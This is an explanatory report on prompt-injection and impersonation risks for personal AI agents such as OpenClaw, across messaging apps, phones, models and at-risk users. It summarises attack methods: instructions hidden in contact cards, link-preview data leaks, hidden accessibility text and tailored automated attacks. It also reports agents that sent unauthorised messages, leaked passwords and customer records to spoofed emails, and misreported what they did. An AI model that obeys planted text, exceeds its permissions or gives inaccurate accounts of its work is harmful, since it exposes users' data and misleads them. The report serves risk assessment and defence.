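The design of a messaging app partly determines which of these flaws its adapter can have. Copying a name matters most where people can freely choose and change their names, as on Discord. Forged requests matter more where the app calls the agent over the web, as Google Chat does, than where the agent keeps its own connection open, as with Feishu. WhatsApp is among the 15 integrations but not among the examples in the table, possibly because it ties accounts to phone numbers. But iMessage also relies on phone numbers, along with email addresses, and its adapter still had the sender-list flaw.

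Suwansathit and colleagues mostly blame OpenClaw's structure. Different developers wrote the adapters separately, with no shared code for checking identity, and so repeated one another's mistakes.

Advisory counts are a poor measure of which app is safest because they depend on where researchers look. Channel advisories rose from 35 to 119 in about two months while the developers were fixing flaws, so the rise mostly reflects more searching. The apps that attract English-speaking security researchers are likely to have the most advisories.

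The 15 integrations did not include Zalo, Vietnam's main home-grown messenger, but its adapter had the same display-name flaw. An analyst later found the flaw there and in four other places by turning old OpenClaw advisories into rules for searching the code, The Hacker News (2026) reported in June. OpenClaw's developers have fixed all five. LINE and WeChat weren't among the 15 either, which is almost no evidence of how safe their adapters are. A fair comparison would run the same tests on every adapter.

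An agent can also misidentify a sender after a message gets past the adapter. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents on Discord and email. When one researcher changed a Discord account's name to that of an agent's owner, the agent detected the impostor in the channel they were already using but accepted the impostor in a new private channel. This is a single case, but it suggests that whether an agent recognises its owner can depend on how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

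### What users report and what testers found

Advisories mostly record mistakes in code, but users also complain about how they or others have set up their agents. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collected both kinds of evidence. The study started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues that carried a security label, and kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described concrete problems. It identified 521 instances of known types of software weakness in them.

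Access control failures made up 35.3% of the reported instances, exposure of sensitive data 18.4% and injection 16.7%. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The researchers didn't check whether each reported instance could be exploited or break the figures down by chat app. The shares may not hold for people who reach an agent through Zalo or LINE, who probably differ a lot from Reddit and GitHub users.

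Prompt injection looks much rarer in the advisories, where only 11 of the 470 concern the text the model reads. This is partly because the categories don't match exactly. More basically, developers file an advisory when they can fix a particular mistake, and a model's tendency to follow planted instructions often doesn't come from a mistake in any one line of code.

Penetration tests, in which a hired or in-house team attacks a system with permission, can find weaknesses of both kinds. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM ran in 2025. One targeted an assistant for fixing software on GitHub and the other a platform for building agents; neither involved a chat app. In both tests, the team ran its own commands on the machines hosting the agents.

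The GitHub test is still relevant to chat apps because of how the testers got around human approval. They could put text in a bug report that the assistant read but the user couldn't see. The developers had assumed that a user who asked the assistant to work on a bug report was agreeing to whatever it did next.

Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes the same mismatch on WhatsApp. The security company's researchers hid instructions in parts of contact cards and location pins that the app doesn't fully display. When a user passed one to OpenClaw, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent downloaded and ran the researchers' program. Instructions hidden in an image failed, and Imperva suggests that models have seen many image attacks in training but few that use contact cards.

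Imperva gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. OpenClaw's developers responded in version 2026.4.23 by separating these fields from the user's message and marking them as untrusted. Imperva saw similar handling of contacts and locations in other assistants.

An attacker may need only an ordinary-looking email to get sensitive data from an agent. Varonis, another security company, gave an OpenClaw agent a mailbox of invented business data and sent it such emails, The Hacker News reports. In one, the sender posed as a team leader dealing with an emergency, and the agent sent passwords and access keys. Another made a routine request for customer data, and the agent sent records of 247 customers. It did this despite instructions to verify senders. The agent did better against technical tricks and stopped before granting access to a fake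 timesheet app.

Someone who reaches their agent only by chat has some protection from this, because an unknown sender would have received a pairing code. Email has no such step, so once an agent reads an inbox, anyone who knows the address can send it text, whatever the owner's chat settings are.

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code from February 2026. They found layered defences that relied heavily on lists of what the agent may do and who may talk to it. Separate lists apply to the whole system, each agent, each conversation and each tool, with complicated rules about which takes precedence. Owners can easily leave a gap without noticing, and those without technical training seem especially likely to do so.

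### Links that leak data without a click

The messaging app can affect what an attacker gains from planting an instruction in an agent's input. Many apps fetch a link as soon as it appears in a chat, to show a title and picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes how a planted instruction can make an agent send its user a link that points to the attacker's server and contains private data. The app then sends the data to that server when it fetches the preview, even if the user never clicks the link.

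OpenClaw on Telegram had this weakness in its default setup when PromptArmor tested it, though owners can turn link previews off. PromptArmor also let people test their own agents. According to a blog post about the results, Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*, OpenClaw leaked data through Telegram and Discord, but using it with WhatsApp or Signal was among the safer combinations. Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio accounted for the largest share of the leaks, but that may only be because many Teams users took the test.

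The problem is older than OpenClaw. Willison (2024) described it for Slack and Discord in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, and passed on a tip that apps posting to Slack can turn link previews off. Two years later, users still depended on each agent's developers to do this.

### How messaging habits could change exposure

Exposure (how often attack attempts reach a person's agent) is much harder to measure than flaws in code. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point recorded a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. That figure combines all channels, so it doesn't show the rate for messaging apps alone.

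None of the audits above recorded which countries users lived in or how they used their chat apps. But OpenClaw's documentation and the tests show how particular habits change what an agent reads. The effects on exposure below are inferences from this evidence. Applying them to a country would also require survey data on how common each habit is there.

**Large groups** expose the agent to messages from more people. Owners can make the agent respond only when mentioned by name, and can restrict who may trigger it. But in some apps OpenClaw can also read, as background, messages that aren't addressed to it. Suppose each other member has a 0.1% chance per year of posting something malicious, knowingly or not. The chance that at least one does so is 0.4% in a group with four other members and 18% in a group with 199 (1 − 0.999¹⁹⁹). The 0.1% is invented, and a family group and a neighbourhood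 group surely differ in more than size.

Forwarding gets a stranger's text past the agent's list of approved senders, because the person who forwards it is on the list. Imperva's attack works this way, since the user shares the contact card with the agent. The company worries that a popular item could carry an instruction to thousands of agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes an untested scenario in which the attack is hidden in a "Good morning" greeting that people forward on WhatsApp or Signal. If the scenario is realistic, people whose relatives forward a lot of messages would be more exposed, even if they never accept messages from strangers.

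Voice notes add a transcription step that the user can't easily check. OpenClaw's *Audio and voice notes* explains that the agent replaces the original message with a transcript of the recording, and that spoken commands work like typed ones. By default, the agent doesn't show the user the transcript. Meta's *Audio messages* describes WhatsApp's own automatic transcripts, but these could differ from the text the agent receives.

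A user can skim a long forwarded text for anything odd, but would have to listen to all of a recording to check it. Poor transcription could also make the risk depend on language. If the model transcribes a language badly, it might garble a spoken attack and make it harmless, or garble the user's own instruction and make the agent do the wrong thing. None of the tests above included a spoken injection, so it is unclear whether poor transcription raises or lowers the risk.

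Identifying contacts by phone number should prevent attacks that rely on copying a display name, but someone who acquires an approved contact's old number could pass as that contact, much like a person who claims an abandoned Telegram username. Phone companies reassign old numbers, and criminals sometimes take over a number by deceiving the company. People who often change prepaid numbers would be more exposed to such impersonation, unless their friends remove the old numbers from their agents' lists of approved contacts.

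Doing business by chat may raise exposure the most, because a shopkeeper can't require every new customer to get approval. If she opens her agent to everyone, she gives up the pairing step. According to OpenClaw's documentation, this also effectively opens the agent's built-in commands to everyone on the channel, unless she sets a separate list. All direct messages share one continuing conversation by default, so one customer's text could affect how the agent treats the next. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of spread between users as a separate risk.

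Banking by chat mainly raises the loss from a successful attack, because the agent that reads the messages can also move money. The test of Bunq's assistant showed that a payment description can carry a prompt injection too. A trader who takes many small payments from strangers would therefore expose her agent to attacks through both messages and payment descriptions, although she could prevent the second kind by not giving the agent access to her bank account.

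### Attacks on WhatsApp and other widely used apps

Published attacks on agents in popular chat apps are mostly demonstrations by researchers. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs built a tool that appeared to supply a random fact each day. SmarterArticles reports that if a user had also connected WhatsApp, the tool could make the agent misuse that approved connection to send the user's whole message history to an outsider. The weakness was in how agents trust the tools people add, so a different chat app would probably not have helped.

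Other agents don't use OpenClaw's sender lists. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers could take over Google's Gemini assistant on Android phones by planting text in notifications. The Russian-language article *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a hidden command in Hebrew got past the defences of OpenAI's Atlas and other AI browsers. That result alone doesn't show that the defences are weaker in Hebrew than in English, which would require testing the same attack in both languages.

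The documented fixes for Telegram, WhatsApp and Zalo came from OpenClaw's developers, not from the companies that run the apps, and they protect only people who install the update. The Hacker News reports that the Dutch data protection authority told people not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive information.

Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026) reported that the South Korean companies Kakao, Naver and Danggeun restricted their employees' use of OpenClaw in February 2026. The restrictions covered company systems, not KakaoTalk users. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions data exposure incidents but doesn't describe an attack through KakaoTalk.

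### What closed platforms can prevent

The owner of a messaging app can tightly limit an outside agent, as Tencent has done on WeChat. On 22 March 2026, Tencent launched ClawBot, which lets people talk to OpenClaw as a contact inside WeChat, which has over a billion monthly users according to Reuters. According to Tencent's description, reproduced by GMTEight, nobody else can add a user's ClawBot, it can't join groups, and it doesn't operate the user's WeChat account. DIGITIMES reports that each user can connect only one agent and that analysts think Tencent put security first.

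These limits remove two of the routes above, messages from strangers and messages in large groups. They can't stop an injection in a web page the agent visits. Users can also still forward harmful content themselves, because ClawBot accepts images, videos and files (TechNode, 2026). A WeChat user who forwards a lot could therefore still be highly exposed.

Tencent could also, in principle, block a known attack for every user at once, without waiting for them to update anything. *Tencent Did Not Open WeChat* (2026), one programmer's reading of the connecting code, found that logins, messages and media all go through Tencent's servers. The same routing means that users have to trust Tencent with everything they send their agent, which is a serious drawback for anyone with reason to fear surveillance.

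Kakao lets OpenClaw use selected tools, including Kakao services, through its PlayMCP platform instead of putting the agent inside KakaoTalk. According to Digital Today, the user has to consent, the token for making the connection expires after ten minutes, and the user can disconnect the agent at any time. These controls limit what the agent can reach, but once connected it might still follow a prompt injection from another source.

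KakaoTalk also screens accounts centrally. Kakao's *Automated Detection* lists behaviour that can lead to restrictions, such as opening too many chats in a short time or using a foreign virtual number from an unverified carrier. Kakao's *Safety Report/Automated Detection* gives half-yearly counts of the accounts that users blocked or reported after seeing a warning sign. Kakao built these measures to protect people from phishing and spam. They would probably also hinder a criminal trying to message thousands of agents, but the counts don't measure this effect.

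Apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, can restrict suspicious accounts, but their servers can't read private messages to look for prompt injections. Any check on the content has to happen on the user's side, where the agent reads the decrypted text. Users of these apps therefore depend more on the agent's own guard and on how well it handles their language.

Closing a messaging app to agents could also make some users less safe. A KakaoTalk user who wants an agent to answer messages might use an unofficial connection, or an agent that operates the phone's screen, and lose whatever protection an official channel would have offered. Whether closed platforms make their users safer overall depends partly on how many people do this.

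## Phones, operating systems and the model a user can afford

An agent that operates a phone's screen can use almost any app, including one whose owner tries to block agents. It looks at the screen, decides what to tap or type, and repeats until it has finished the task. The user's risk depends on how the agent reads the screen, which phone she owns and which model makes the decisions. Her choice of phone and model depends partly on how much she can spend.

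### How an agent operates a phone

Some agents work from screenshots alone, but many also read Android's accessibility tree, a structured list of an app's text and buttons, made mainly for screen readers and similar tools. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, explain that using the tree is cheaper and more reliable than using screenshots alone. But an app can add text to the tree that never appears on the screen, so an attacker can give the agent instructions that the user can't see.

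Screenshots can also contain things that people don't see. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, hid instructions in text at 2% to 5% opacity and in the pixels behind a phone's rounded corners. Their seven attacks all assume that the victim has installed a malicious app. Each of the five open-source agents they tested was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks. These agents run on a computer that controls the phone through a debugging connection meant for developers, and a malicious app could use the agents to run commands on that computer too.

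Agents built into phones by the manufacturer seem to resist some tricks better than other agents do. *From Assistants to Adversaries*, a 2025 study of nine phone agents, found several flaws in every agent, but forged images of buttons did not fool the four built-in ones. Transparent overlays worked against seven of the nine, including one built-in commercial agent.

A third route avoids the screen by letting an agent call specific actions that an app offers. Google's AppFunctions, one of the early tools announced in *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026), works this way. For apps that don't offer such actions, Google's assistant Gemini can operate the screen. Google says on its Android Developers site that users can watch Gemini work and take over at any point, and that Gemini should alert them before sensitive steps such as a purchase. A planted instruction to forward an email might not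 trigger that alert.

Gemini operates only approved apps. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that each app must also have a matching signing certificate, which should keep out fake copies. The list includes the Indian delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. A Swiggy customer therefore can't lose money through Gemini using the app, but she may turn to an agent with fewer restrictions.

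Some evidence suggests that structured connections are safer than screens. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in messages, web pages, social posts, stored files and the responses of connected tools. All six agents they tested followed instructions from tools least often. AppFunctions may have the same advantage, though the researchers didn't test it.

### How often the attacks succeed

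Two other studies help show what determines whether an attack works. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ready-made attacks with ones tailored to each agent. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited real app screenshots to put a lure in a review or comment, then asked models what they would do next.

| Study | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Li and colleagues | 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, six agents | 40% to 67% |
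| Jin, Wang and colleagues | 83 attacks in 12 Android apps, three agents | 7% to 35% ready-made, 85% to 86% tailored |
| Deivasigamani and colleagues | 420 runs on physical Android phones, two agents with two models each | 15% to 82% |
| Guo and colleagues | 1,111 screenshots from ten apps, five models | 23% to 30% |

In the tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, the most capable agent was the easiest to hijack. Gemini 3 Pro followed the planted instructions 66.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised for operating screens. Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash also followed them less often than Pro, 57.9% of the time with a reasoning step and 51.2% without.

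Those rates leave out runs where the agent never reached the planted text, which were 12 of 142 tasks for Gemini 3 Pro and 53 for MAI-UI-8B. If every task is counted, the hijack rates are 61% and 25%. A user of the smaller agent would suffer fewer hijacks, but largely because it often fails before it reaches the planted text. Neither agent was very useful under attack. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the attack and finished the user's task 39 times, and MAI-UI-8B did so 42 times.

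A warning that on-screen content is untrusted reduced attack success from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. The number of tasks in which the agent resisted the attack but failed to finish the user's work rose from 5 to 19.

Jin, Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern with ready-made attacks, which they adapted from earlier benchmarks. These succeeded 6.8% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34.5% of the time against GUI-Owl, an open model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. The results probably differ partly because Chen's team wrote each injection to fit the task, whereas the ready-made ones often didn't suit the app. A strong model may ignore an instruction that looks out of place but follow one that looks like part of the task.

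The tailored attacks support this explanation. The automated attacker tracks how an agent works through a task and picks a screen where the agent faces an important decision. It writes several versions of the planted text, tries the most convincing ones and rewrites them based on the agent's response, for up to 15 rounds. These attacks succeeded on 85.1% of tasks for both Gemini and GUI-Owl, so the stronger model no longer had an advantage.

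Users of the stronger agent, Gemini, were also less likely to notice a hijack, because the agent more often finished their task anyway. Among tasks that each agent could normally complete, Gemini still finished the user's task after 68% of successful hijacks, compared with 46% for GUI-Owl.

Deivasigamani and colleagues kept the agent software the same and changed only the model. The attack told the agent to look up the phone's build number and include it in its answer. With the agent Mobile-Use, the attack succeeded in 30 of 40 runs when the model was Gemma 4 31B and in 6 of 40 when it was Qwen3.6 35B. With another agent, MobileRun, it succeeded in 82% of runs with Gemma and 54% with Qwen. Each combination of attack and set-up was run only five times, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 30 and 6 is too large to be chance.

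Guo and colleagues found that the choice of model affected an attack's success less than the app or the attacker's goal did. Average attack success ranged from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, but differed by only 7 percentage points between models. Someone who uses an agent mainly for shopping may therefore be at more risk than someone who uses the same agent to watch videos. However, the five models were all fairly small or old, so we can learn little from the study about what a user gains by paying for a much better one. The study also tested only the agent's next action, not a whole task.

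None of these studies compares Android with iOS. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on 133 tasks on simulated iPhones, but it measures ability and includes no attacks. The paper explains that an outside agent on a real iPhone would normally see only the screen, because getting structured data requires Apple's developer tools on a Mac. This limit should protect iPhone users from text hidden in an accessibility tree, but not from an instruction in an ordinary message.

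The same restriction makes outside agents less useful on iPhones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 52% when it also had the structured data. iPhone owners may therefore be safer from these agents partly because the agents can do less on their phones.

### Who has which phone

iPhones are much more common in rich countries. Jang and colleagues cite figures from the web analytics company StatCounter that put the iPhone's share of mobile use in the United States at 58% to 60%. In Africa, iPhones account for 14.7% of mobile web traffic, according to Brandspur's *Nigeria Drives Majority Of Africa’s iPhone Usage As Premium Smartphone Demand Grows* (2026), which also draws on StatCounter.

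The worldwide shares of Android and iOS depend on what is counted. Android had 68.5% of mobile web traffic and iOS 31.3% from January to September 2026, according to StatCounter figures cited by MobiLoud. Android has around 80% of active connections and iOS around 17%, according to *Platforms in play* from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association. iPhone owners probably browse more, which would inflate their share of traffic. Traffic figures can also vary by source. StatCounter puts the iPhone's share in Nigeria at 14.1%, while 2025 figures from the network company Cloudflare, reposted by MEXC, put it at 26%.

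These shares show where attacks on Android agents could matter most, but they don't show that Android users are in more danger. Most Android owners may not use an agent that operates their phone, and iOS agents could do just as badly if they were tested.

Most of the attacks above only put text where the agent will read it, so they don't need a flaw in the operating system that a security update could fix. An old phone would therefore often be no more exposed than a new one running the same agent. Some attacks are easier on older versions of Android, though. One attack by Zhang, Xie and colleagues tampers with the screenshots that an agent saves. Before Android 10, a malicious app needs only permission to write to shared storage to do this, while from Android 11 it needs a separate permission to manage all files.

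None of the four studies in the table varied the phone's age or price, so they can't show how much a cheap or outdated phone adds to the risk. Jin and Wang's team, for example, ran everything on emulated phones with Android 14 and 8 GB of memory. A useful test would repeat the same attacks on popular cheap phones, both while the maker still supplies updates and after it stops.

The risk also depends on where people get their apps. Jin and Wang's team also tested fake dialog boxes in unofficial copies of apps, such as versions without advertising. Agents accepted dialogs tailored by the attacker 89% to 96% of the time, compared with 78% to 82% for planted text. People who install such copies to avoid advertising or save money would be more exposed, even if their agent uses a strong model.

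When people's only computer is a phone, a single hijacked agent may be able to reach their bank, email and messages, and they have no second device on which to check what it did. They avoid attacks that spread to a connected computer, because they can't run agents that need one.

### Which agents people can get

The best-known personal agents reached paying customers and rich countries first. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026 for its more expensive plans. On 2 December it extended them to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes this as a worldwide release, but the same $20 is a much larger share of income in Nigeria than in Norway.

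In September, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) described the company's Muse agent as "built for everyone". Muse became available in the United Kingdom on 24 November, on iOS, Android, the web and WhatsApp (Levytam, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*, 2026), and in the European Union on 7 December (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026).

Google's phone automation began with six apps, including Uber, DoorDash and Starbucks, and only on expensive phones. Gemini Intelligence, Google's wider set of features, reached the Pixel 10 series and the Motorola Signature 27 in November. Williams (2026) points out in *Google expands AI features to more Android phones* that Google's announcement named no African country.

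A cheap phone doesn't necessarily mean a weak model. According to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), Muse gives each user a virtual machine. The phone therefore doesn't have to run the agent itself, and someone with an old Android phone could in principle use the same model through WhatsApp as someone with a new iPhone. Gemini also reached Android Go, the version of Android for the cheapest phones, in June, according to *Some of the cheapest Android phones are finally joining the Gemini era* (Bonggolto, 2026). That made the assistant available on those phones, but it doesn't mean the assistant can operate them.

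Free agents are not always weak. In *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*, Bonggolto (2026) reported in November that people could use the agent for free to shop and call businesses. Price and model size are most clearly linked in agents that run entirely on the phone, because a phone's memory limits them to small models such as GUI-Owl. These agents can keep private data off a company's servers, so a user may have to choose between privacy and a model that is harder to fool.

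A developer may also release an agent in a country without testing its security in the languages people speak there. A worldwide release could give Amharic speakers a strong model but a guard that handles Amharic badly.

### Does the model matter more than the language?

Several tests suggest that the choice of model affects security risk. Switching models changed the results more than switching languages did in the agent tests by Talokar and colleagues and in the guard tests by Demirkiran and Ernstberger. Results for the two models in the joint government exercise also differed widely. On phones, switching models changed the success rate of some attacks fivefold.

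If this is right, closing the language gap in a weak model would still leave its users with most of their risk. Giving them a stronger model could help more, and people can switch agents more easily than languages. Developers could also protect many people by making their cheapest models more secure.

The tests by Hofman and colleagues are less favourable to the argument. In English, attacks succeeded 1.5 times as often against Qwen2 7B as against GPT-5 mini. Language made about as much difference, since attacks against GPT-5 mini succeeded on average 1.4 times as often in other languages as in English. In five of the 11 other languages, GPT-5 mini was easier to attack than Qwen2 7B was in English. Qwen2 7B was the safer of the two in Chinese and Japanese, so a model that is safer in English may be less safe for speakers of those languages.

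These comparisons also depend on which models and languages the researchers chose. Adding one model that performs very badly makes the differences between models look larger, and adding Amharic or Uyghur might do the same for languages. The phone studies didn't compare languages. A fairer comparison would test the models people in each country have, in the languages they use.

Even where the choice of model greatly affects risk, a more expensive model may not be safer. Gemini 3 Pro was easier to hijack than the cheaper Flash. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are both open models of similar total size, yet the same attacks succeeded up to five times as often against one as against the other. A better model seems to help most against attacks that criminals send to many people without adapting them. It gave no protection against the tailored attacks on phones, so it may do less for someone whom an attacker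 targets individually.

Wealthier users may still face the most attacks on agents today, because more of them have agents. In Africa, 63% of people live within reach of mobile internet but don't use it, and another 9% have no coverage, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa* (2026). Even if people don't have agents, criminals can use their own to scam them by phone or text message.

In a hypothetical country, 30% of people use an agent, and each user has a 2% chance per year of suffering a successful attack. In a second hypothetical country, only 3% use one, but each user's yearly chance is 8% because their agents are weaker.

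| | Use an agent | Risk per user | Victims per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 30% | 2% | 6 |
| Second country now | 3% | 8% | 2.4 |
| Second country later, with safer agents | 30% | 4% | 12 |

The first country has more victims now, even though each user there faces a quarter of the risk that a user in the second country does. If agents become as common in the second country as in the first, and the second country's risk per user halves, it will have twice as many victims per person as the first.

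Falling prices could cause this kind of change quickly. Suppose, for example, that the price of an agent with given abilities fell tenfold in a year, from $20 a month to $2. People who can't afford Dots now might then get an equally capable agent, while those who can pay more move on to a newer one.

The price of a capable model may fall faster than the price of a secure one. A developer can build a smaller model that matches an older model's test scores but is worse at recognising planted instructions. New users would then get an agent that can do what the older model could, including move money, but with weaker protection.

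## Interviews with people at higher digital risk

Two people with the same phone, language and agent can face very different risks. A criminal or a government has more reason to attack a journalist with confidential sources than to attack her neighbour, and a woman whose abusive husband knows her passcode has an attacker at home. Both are at-risk users, people who face greater digital threats because of what they do, who they are, where they are or whom they are with.

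*SoK: A Framework for Unifying At-Risk User Research* (Warford, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on people at higher digital risk. The researchers screened the titles and abstracts of 6,428 papers from eight computing conferences, added 12 papers from elsewhere and kept 85. These cover 31 categories of people, including foster teenagers, sex workers, refugees and emergency-room staff. The researchers identified ten factors that raise a person's risk and sorted them into three groups.

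| Group | Risk factor | Example from the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Legal or political | Sudan's government shut off mobile data in 2019 to hinder activists |
| Societal | Oppression or stigmatisation | Attackers threaten to "out" transgender people |
| Societal | Social expectations and norms | Women share phones with relatives because custom requires it |
| Relationships | Relationship with the attacker | An abusive partner installs spyware |
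| Relationships | Reliance on a third party | Refugees give caseworkers their passwords |
| Relationships | Access to other at-risk users | Attackers target journalists to reach their sources |
| Personal | Prominence | National election campaigns attract more focused attacks than local ones |
| Personal | Lack of money or time | People keep old phones that no longer get security updates |
| Personal | Unmet accessibility needs | Refugees learning English struggle to tell scam calls from real ones |
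| Personal | Access to a sensitive resource | Emergency-room staff can open patients' records |

Attacks linked to societal risk factors mostly hit anyone in a population, while those linked to relationships tend to target one particular person. Attacks linked to personal circumstances are also mostly untargeted, except when the person is prominent. A stronger model seems to help mainly against attacks that aren't tailored to their target, so it may protect someone whose only risk factor is poverty more than it protects a prominent activist.

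Most of the groups have more than one risk factor, and some factors make others worse. For example, survivors of partner abuse had particular difficulty protecting themselves and their children online if they also had little money.

### How people protect themselves, and what stops them

Many at-risk users rely on other people for protection. They ask relatives or charities for help and check strangers' identities before trusting them. Sudanese activists, for instance, met newcomers in person or asked mutual friends about them before adding them to sensitive group chats. Some people reveal a secret themselves so that nobody can blackmail them with it, and others ask the attacker to stop.

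Most of the groups also protect themselves by using technology less. They censor what they post or delete accounts, and some trafficking survivors abandon their devices. Staying away from technology often feels safer to people in these groups, which Warford and colleagues call a troubling signal.

Technical protections include encrypted messaging, privacy settings, stronger logins and separate accounts for separate parts of life. Carers sometimes install monitoring apps. But few people used the strongest tools. In one study, only a few partner-abuse survivors had turned on two-factor authentication. Across all the groups, only some activists and journalists used tools such as Tor or a virtual private network to disguise their web traffic.

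More urgent needs keep people from protecting themselves. Homeless people disliked public Wi-Fi but used it to apply for housing and jobs, and a human rights activist asked whether to spend half a day on digital security or "do work". People also often know too little to counter their attackers, especially when the attacker is a government or a partner.

Designers also assume things that aren't true for everyone, such as that each phone has one user or that everyone can receive a login code. Sudanese activists couldn't turn on two-factor authentication on one platform because US sanctions barred it from recognising Sudanese phone numbers. People in Cambodia found the Khmer translation of "privacy" in social media settings hard to understand, so even a correctly translated warning may not help.

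Agents could undermine some of these protections. A sex worker who keeps her work and personal accounts separate loses much of that separation if she connects both to one agent, because the agent may remember details from one account and mention them in the other. This is an inference, since the studies predate agents that ordinary people could use.

The framework is also limited by the papers it draws on, most of which date from 2016 to 2020 and which focus heavily on Western countries, especially the United States. If it doesn't link a factor to a group, researchers may just not have asked about that link. The framework explains why some people face more danger but doesn't measure how much more, so it can't be used to find the number of attempted attacks on each group.

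### What an agent would change

For four of the factors, an agent could change the risk in fairly obvious ways. The findings about people below come from the studies that Warford and colleagues reviewed, and the claims about agents are inferences from how current agents work.

Sambasivan and colleagues found that social norms in South Asia led women to share devices or accounts with family members. Other researchers found similar habits among rural women in Greenland. Sharing can be dangerous when a private conversation could ruin someone's reputation. In conservative regions, attackers have threatened to leak women's chats with men.

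An agent with a memory would make it harder to keep anything private on a shared phone. A woman might delete a chat before handing the phone to her brother, but the agent could have stored what she said and bring it up when he asks a related question. OpenClaw uses approved-sender lists to keep strangers out, but these wouldn't help because they are based on the account, not on who is holding the phone.

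Sharing an agent could also spread the damage from an outside attack. Suppose four relatives each receive five attempted injections a year, and 2% succeed. With separate agents, each relative can expect 0.1 successful attacks a year. If they share one agent that can reach everyone's accounts, it receives all 20 attempts, and each relative can expect 0.4 attacks a year that expose their accounts. The numbers are invented, but the fourfold increase would hold for any low success rate, as long as each success exposes all four people.

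**An attacker in the household.** Abusive partners often have physical access to the victim's phone, know the passwords or can demand them, and know enough about the victim to guess what she will do. Survivors respond by changing passwords, opening new accounts or buying new devices.

An agent could make it much easier for an abuser to monitor his victim. He could pick up his victim's phone and ask whom she has been writing to and where she plans to go, and the agent would probably treat him as its user. This isn't a prompt injection, because he doesn't plant anything in text that the agent reads. It isn't really a jailbreak either, since agents are supposed to summarise messages and look up bookings. A guard that looks for planted instructions wouldn't detect his requests, so a low attack success rate in the tests of agents is almost no evidence that this danger is small.

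He could also leave something behind, such as a standing instruction to forward her email, a false entry in the agent's memory, or his own number on the list of approved senders. She might change all her passwords without noticing any of these. If he set up the agent, its requests for approval might go to him.

**Some people rely on others for help.** People with visual impairments have sent photos to strangers paid to identify objects for them, and older adults with cognitive impairments share passwords with carers. The helpers usually mean well, but they see private things, and an attacker can gain access by hacking or impersonating them.

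If a helper sets up an agent, the person who depends on it may not know what it is allowed to do. If a caseworker uses one agent for all her clients and gives it the documents and passwords of 40 refugees, one planted instruction could expose all 40. An agent may also let people manage without a helper, who could have misused their passwords but might also have noticed a scam.

**Unmet accessibility needs** include disabilities, cognitive impairments, language barriers and children's limited understanding. Some older adults with mild cognitive impairment had trouble remembering whether they had bought something, which made it hard to tell fraud from a purchase they had forgotten. If an agent shops for them, an unfamiliar purchase could also be one the agent made by mistake or because someone hijacked it.

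Some safeguards also assume that the user can see. Google expects people to watch Gemini operate an app and take over if something goes wrong, which a blind person can do only if the agent describes its actions in a way that works with a screen reader. But blind users may be more likely to notice attacks that hide instructions from sighted users in Android's accessibility tree, because screen readers use that tree and might read the instructions aloud. A simple test would show whether blind users notice this text or skip past it.

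### What people say about agents and chatbots

Some recent studies let at-risk users try an agent or ask them about AI. The samples are small, and many of the questions are about chatbots or image-description tools, which can't act on a person's accounts.

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on agents. Eight blind people used an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks, through an interface built for screen readers. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, mostly Microsoft Office programs. The agent ran on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of the commands and made partial progress on another 34%. The researchers later ran the same commands on four other models, which completed between 38% and 49%.

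Many of the failures would be hard to notice without sight. In one case, the agent reported that Word had no option for custom margins, though it has one. In another, it chose to save a file as a PDF but never pressed the final Save button. It also looked in the wrong menu when a user asked it to protect a document with a password. Someone who believed the document was protected might share it.

Frequent failures could also hide an attack, because a user whose agent fails at almost half of her commands has little reason to be suspicious when it does something odd. The study included no attacks, so this is only a plausible concern. The study also took place entirely in English, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models.

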